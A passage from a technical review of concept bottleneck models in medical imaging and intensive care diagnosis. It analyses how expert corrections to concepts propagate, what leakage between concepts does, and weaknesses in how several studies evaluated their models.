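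But probes trained on identical labels have to learn the same direction, as with Nicolson and colleagues' red triangles. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a method has captured how a digit and its colour are related.

Raman and colleagues also proposed a way to extend an expert's corrections to other concepts. After the expert supplies the true values of some concepts, the method replaces the model's output for each remaining concept with the average value of the most similar supplied concepts. On bird photographs, this raised accuracy when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups and similarity was measured by how often the labels occurred together. Measuring similarity with concept directions or embeddings instead lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They report that correcting concepts on CheXpert had minimal impact.

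Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a gentler rule. ARDS is acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. When someone changes concept $k$ by $\delta_k$, every other concept changes by

$$\delta_j = \mathrm{Corr}(c_j, c_k)\,\delta_k$$

One patient in the imaginary collection has an X-ray that cuts off the lower lungs, so the model gives effusion a probability of 0.1, the base rate. The visible lungs are clear, which is 50 times as common in patients without oedema as in patients with it, so the oedema output is 0.002. An ultrasound scan then shows an effusion, and the clinician sets the effusion output to 1.

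| Rule | Oedema output after the correction |
|---|---|
| Leave the other outputs alone | 0.002 |
| Copy the most similar corrected concept | 1 |
| Add the correlation times the change | 0.80 |
| Combine the new information with the image (Bayes' rule) | 0.15 |

In this collection, 90% of patients with an effusion have oedema, but the clear lungs are strong evidence against oedema. Bayes' rule can combine these facts if we assume that an effusion does not change how the visible lungs look. Copying ignores the image. Adding 0.80 uses the image only to set the starting value, and making several corrections at once can push an output above 1.

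### A test on patients with lung failure

Narain and colleagues' model uses the records of 1,953 intensive care patients, not images. It predicts 14 concepts, mostly scores for organ failure, from measurements in those records. A language model adds eight more concepts, such as pneumonia and shadows in both lungs, from written notes. These eight go directly to the head that makes the diagnosis, and adding them improved the diagnosis by about 8–10%.

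Narain and colleagues expect the notes to reduce leakage because they were written independently of the study's labels. But the clinician who assigned the labels read free-text notes, radiology reports and heart scans, the same kinds of documents that the language model used. Also, one of the eight concepts, "overall impression of ARDS", is the diagnosis itself. In one case, setting this concept to "no" restored the correct diagnosis, but that amounts to entering the diagnosis by hand.

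Their leakage scores are also inconclusive. Averaged over the 14 predicted concepts, interconcept leakage falls from 0.015 to 0.010 when the notes are added, but concepts-task leakage rises from 0.012 to 0.020. Narain and colleagues treat the rise as negligible and conclude that the notes reduced leakage. Parisini and colleagues' criterion is inconclusive when the two scores move in opposite directions, unless one of the changes is negligible. The scores also exclude the eight concepts from the notes.

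To test corrections, the researchers took patients whom the model had misdiagnosed and changed the values of three concepts. They chose the three whose changes had fixed the most errors when made one at a time. The new values were either the true ones or the averages from the training data.

| Model and inserted values | Missed cases fixed, no spreading | Missed cases fixed, spreading | False alarms fixed, no spreading | False alarms fixed, spreading |
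|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes, true values | 24 of 77 | 38 of 77 | 40 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Without notes, average values | 26 of 77 | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| With notes, true values | 18 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 45 of 55 | 55 of 55 |
| With notes, average values | 17 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 | 31 of 55 |

Narain and colleagues conclude that spreading makes corrections more effective. However, the test included only patients the model had misdiagnosed, and there were only two possible diagnoses, so any change large enough to flip the answer counted as a success. In the model without notes, when corrections were not spread, an average value fixed as many errors as the true value, even though it contains no information about the patient. Spreading changes more inputs, so it would flip more answers even if it made the other concepts less accurate. A fair test would apply the same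 procedure to correctly diagnosed patients and count how many diagnoses became wrong.

### Letting diseases explain the correlation

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, handle dependence in the head. Their model, XpertCausal, reverses the usual order by describing how diseases produce findings. The probability of finding $k$, given the diseases present, is

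$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - b_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j = 1}(1 - \eta_{jk})$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is how strongly disease $j$ produces the finding, and $b_k$ is the chance that the finding appears without any listed disease. One radiologist decided which links could exist between 11 findings and six diagnostic labels, and the model learned the strengths of those links during training. To make a diagnosis, the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of labels.

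Suppose that pneumonia and heart failure are independent, each affects 10% of patients, and each produces opacities with strength 0.6. Heart failure also enlarges the heart with strength 0.7, and each finding has a 5% chance of appearing without either disease. For a patient with opacities and a normal heart, the probability of pneumonia is 50%. If a clinician corrects the heart output to "enlarged", the probability of pneumonia falls to 17%, because heart failure now explains the opacities. The opacity output does not change. Corrections should work this way, but Rafferty and colleagues did not test manual corrections.

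The diagnostic test used 40,083 images from MIMIC-CXR, split into training, validation and test sets. The average AUC was 0.797 for XpertCausal, 0.763 for the same design with unrestricted links, and 0.736 for a decision tree using the same concept outputs. The comparison with the tree does not isolate the effect of the causal structure, because a tree sorts patients into a limited number of groups and so ranks them coarsely. The gain from 0.763 to 0.797 is better evidence that the radiologist's restrictions helped. Without them, the model learned a strong link from pneumothorax to "unremarkable".

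The restrictions apply only to the head. All three models share one concept predictor, so if its "enlarged heart" output partly reflects fluid, all three have the same flaw. The head also receives graded probabilities, which can carry extra information. Because the concepts and diagnoses come from the same reports, some concepts are close to synonyms for diagnoses, such as "infection" for pneumonia.

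### Changing concepts until the diagnosis changes

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, add a bottleneck to an existing image model. They map its frozen features into the embedding space of BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model, and predict concepts from the mapped features. For ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic, they derived 34 concepts from clinical metadata, including ascites, solid or cystic parts and papillary projections (small growths on a cyst's wall). For CheXpert, they took 10 concepts from radiology reports.

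When the diagnosis is wrong, the procedure ranks the concepts by how strongly each one affects the model's output for the correct diagnosis. It tries setting the top concept to 0 or 1, then tries every combination of 0s and 1s for the top two, the top three and so on, until the model gives the correct diagnosis. With five concepts, this takes up to 62 attempts.

The procedure never checks whether the new values are true, so these changes are not corrections in the clinical sense. If erasing a real effusion produces the right diagnosis, the procedure erases it. It also doesn't account for dependence between concepts, so it can set consolidation to 1 and lung opacity to 0, a combination that the definitions rule out. The changes show most directly which inputs the head responds to, although Thapa and colleagues say that the changes separate causal concepts from spurious ones.

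The researchers then retrained the head on the altered concept values paired with the correct diagnoses. On ultrasound images unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753 and the AUC stayed at 0.839. If this test used all 644 of those images, the retrained model classified about eight more of them correctly. On CheXpert, the average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.84, but the AUC for oedema fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Thapa and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. On the ordinary ultrasound test set, the original ensemble was 89% accurate and the bottleneck version was 85% accurate. The two therefore do not always agree, and a fault found in one may not exist in the other.

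### Modelling the dependence or removing it

Modelling the dependence between concepts is easiest to justify when the image is unclear, because other findings then provide evidence about the one that is hard to see. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that interconcept leakage can help here, by giving the model another way to reach the diagnosis when it predicts one concept badly.

Removing dependence protects patients who have only one of the findings, and it makes each output represent the concept it is labelled with. It usually had little effect on accuracy in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, where hard models were about as accurate as graded ones unless the head was too simple for the task. With too simple a head, the hard model's accuracy on one dataset was 0.854 instead of 0.998. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information without rounding the outputs.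 On its image benchmarks, its models' accuracy rose with each further group of corrected concepts, whereas hard models started much lower and improved slowly at first. Researchers do not all agree that leakage is always harmful, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows.

The two aims conflict only if one number has to serve both. A model could report what the image shows about each finding separately, then combine the findings in a second step that clinicians can inspect, as in the Bayes calculation for the clear lungs. Among the medical models, XpertCausal's head comes closest to this. The second step would need adjusting for each hospital, because oedema and effusion are more closely linked on a heart failure ward than in a general clinic. It would also need a concept predictor trained on enough discordant cases to tell the findings apart.

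To test whether a correction works, researchers need patients with expert labels for every finding, including discordant cases and patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. They would correct one finding at a time, count how many diagnoses became right and how many became wrong, and check whether the model's predictions for the other findings moved towards or away from their true values.
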